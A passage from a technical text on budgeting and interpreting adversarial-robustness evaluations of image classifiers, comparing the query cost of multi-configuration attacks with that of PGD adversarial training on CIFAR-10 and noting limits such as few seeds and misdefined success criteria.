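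Testing four attack losses, each with three weight settings, two step-size schedules and five starting points, takes 120 runs per image. At 100 steps per run and two queries per step, that is 24,000 queries per image, and a black-box attack might add 5,000. Testing 1,000 images on 25 networks (five training weights with five seeds each) would take about 725 million queries at one perturbation budget. The tester can avoid many of these queries by dropping each image as soon as one attack succeeds.

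Training the networks may still take more compute than testing them. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD for 100 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes about 110 million queries per network, or 2.75 billion for 25 networks. In this example, even the full test would add only about a quarter to the compute needed for training.

The result would still be an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. Five seeds would give only a rough idea of how often training goes wrong. If the tester defines success wrongly in the first step, the remaining steps may not reveal the mistake. For example, a tester who overlooked the mapping from dummy to real classes could run all 120 attacks and still direct most of them at the wrong target.
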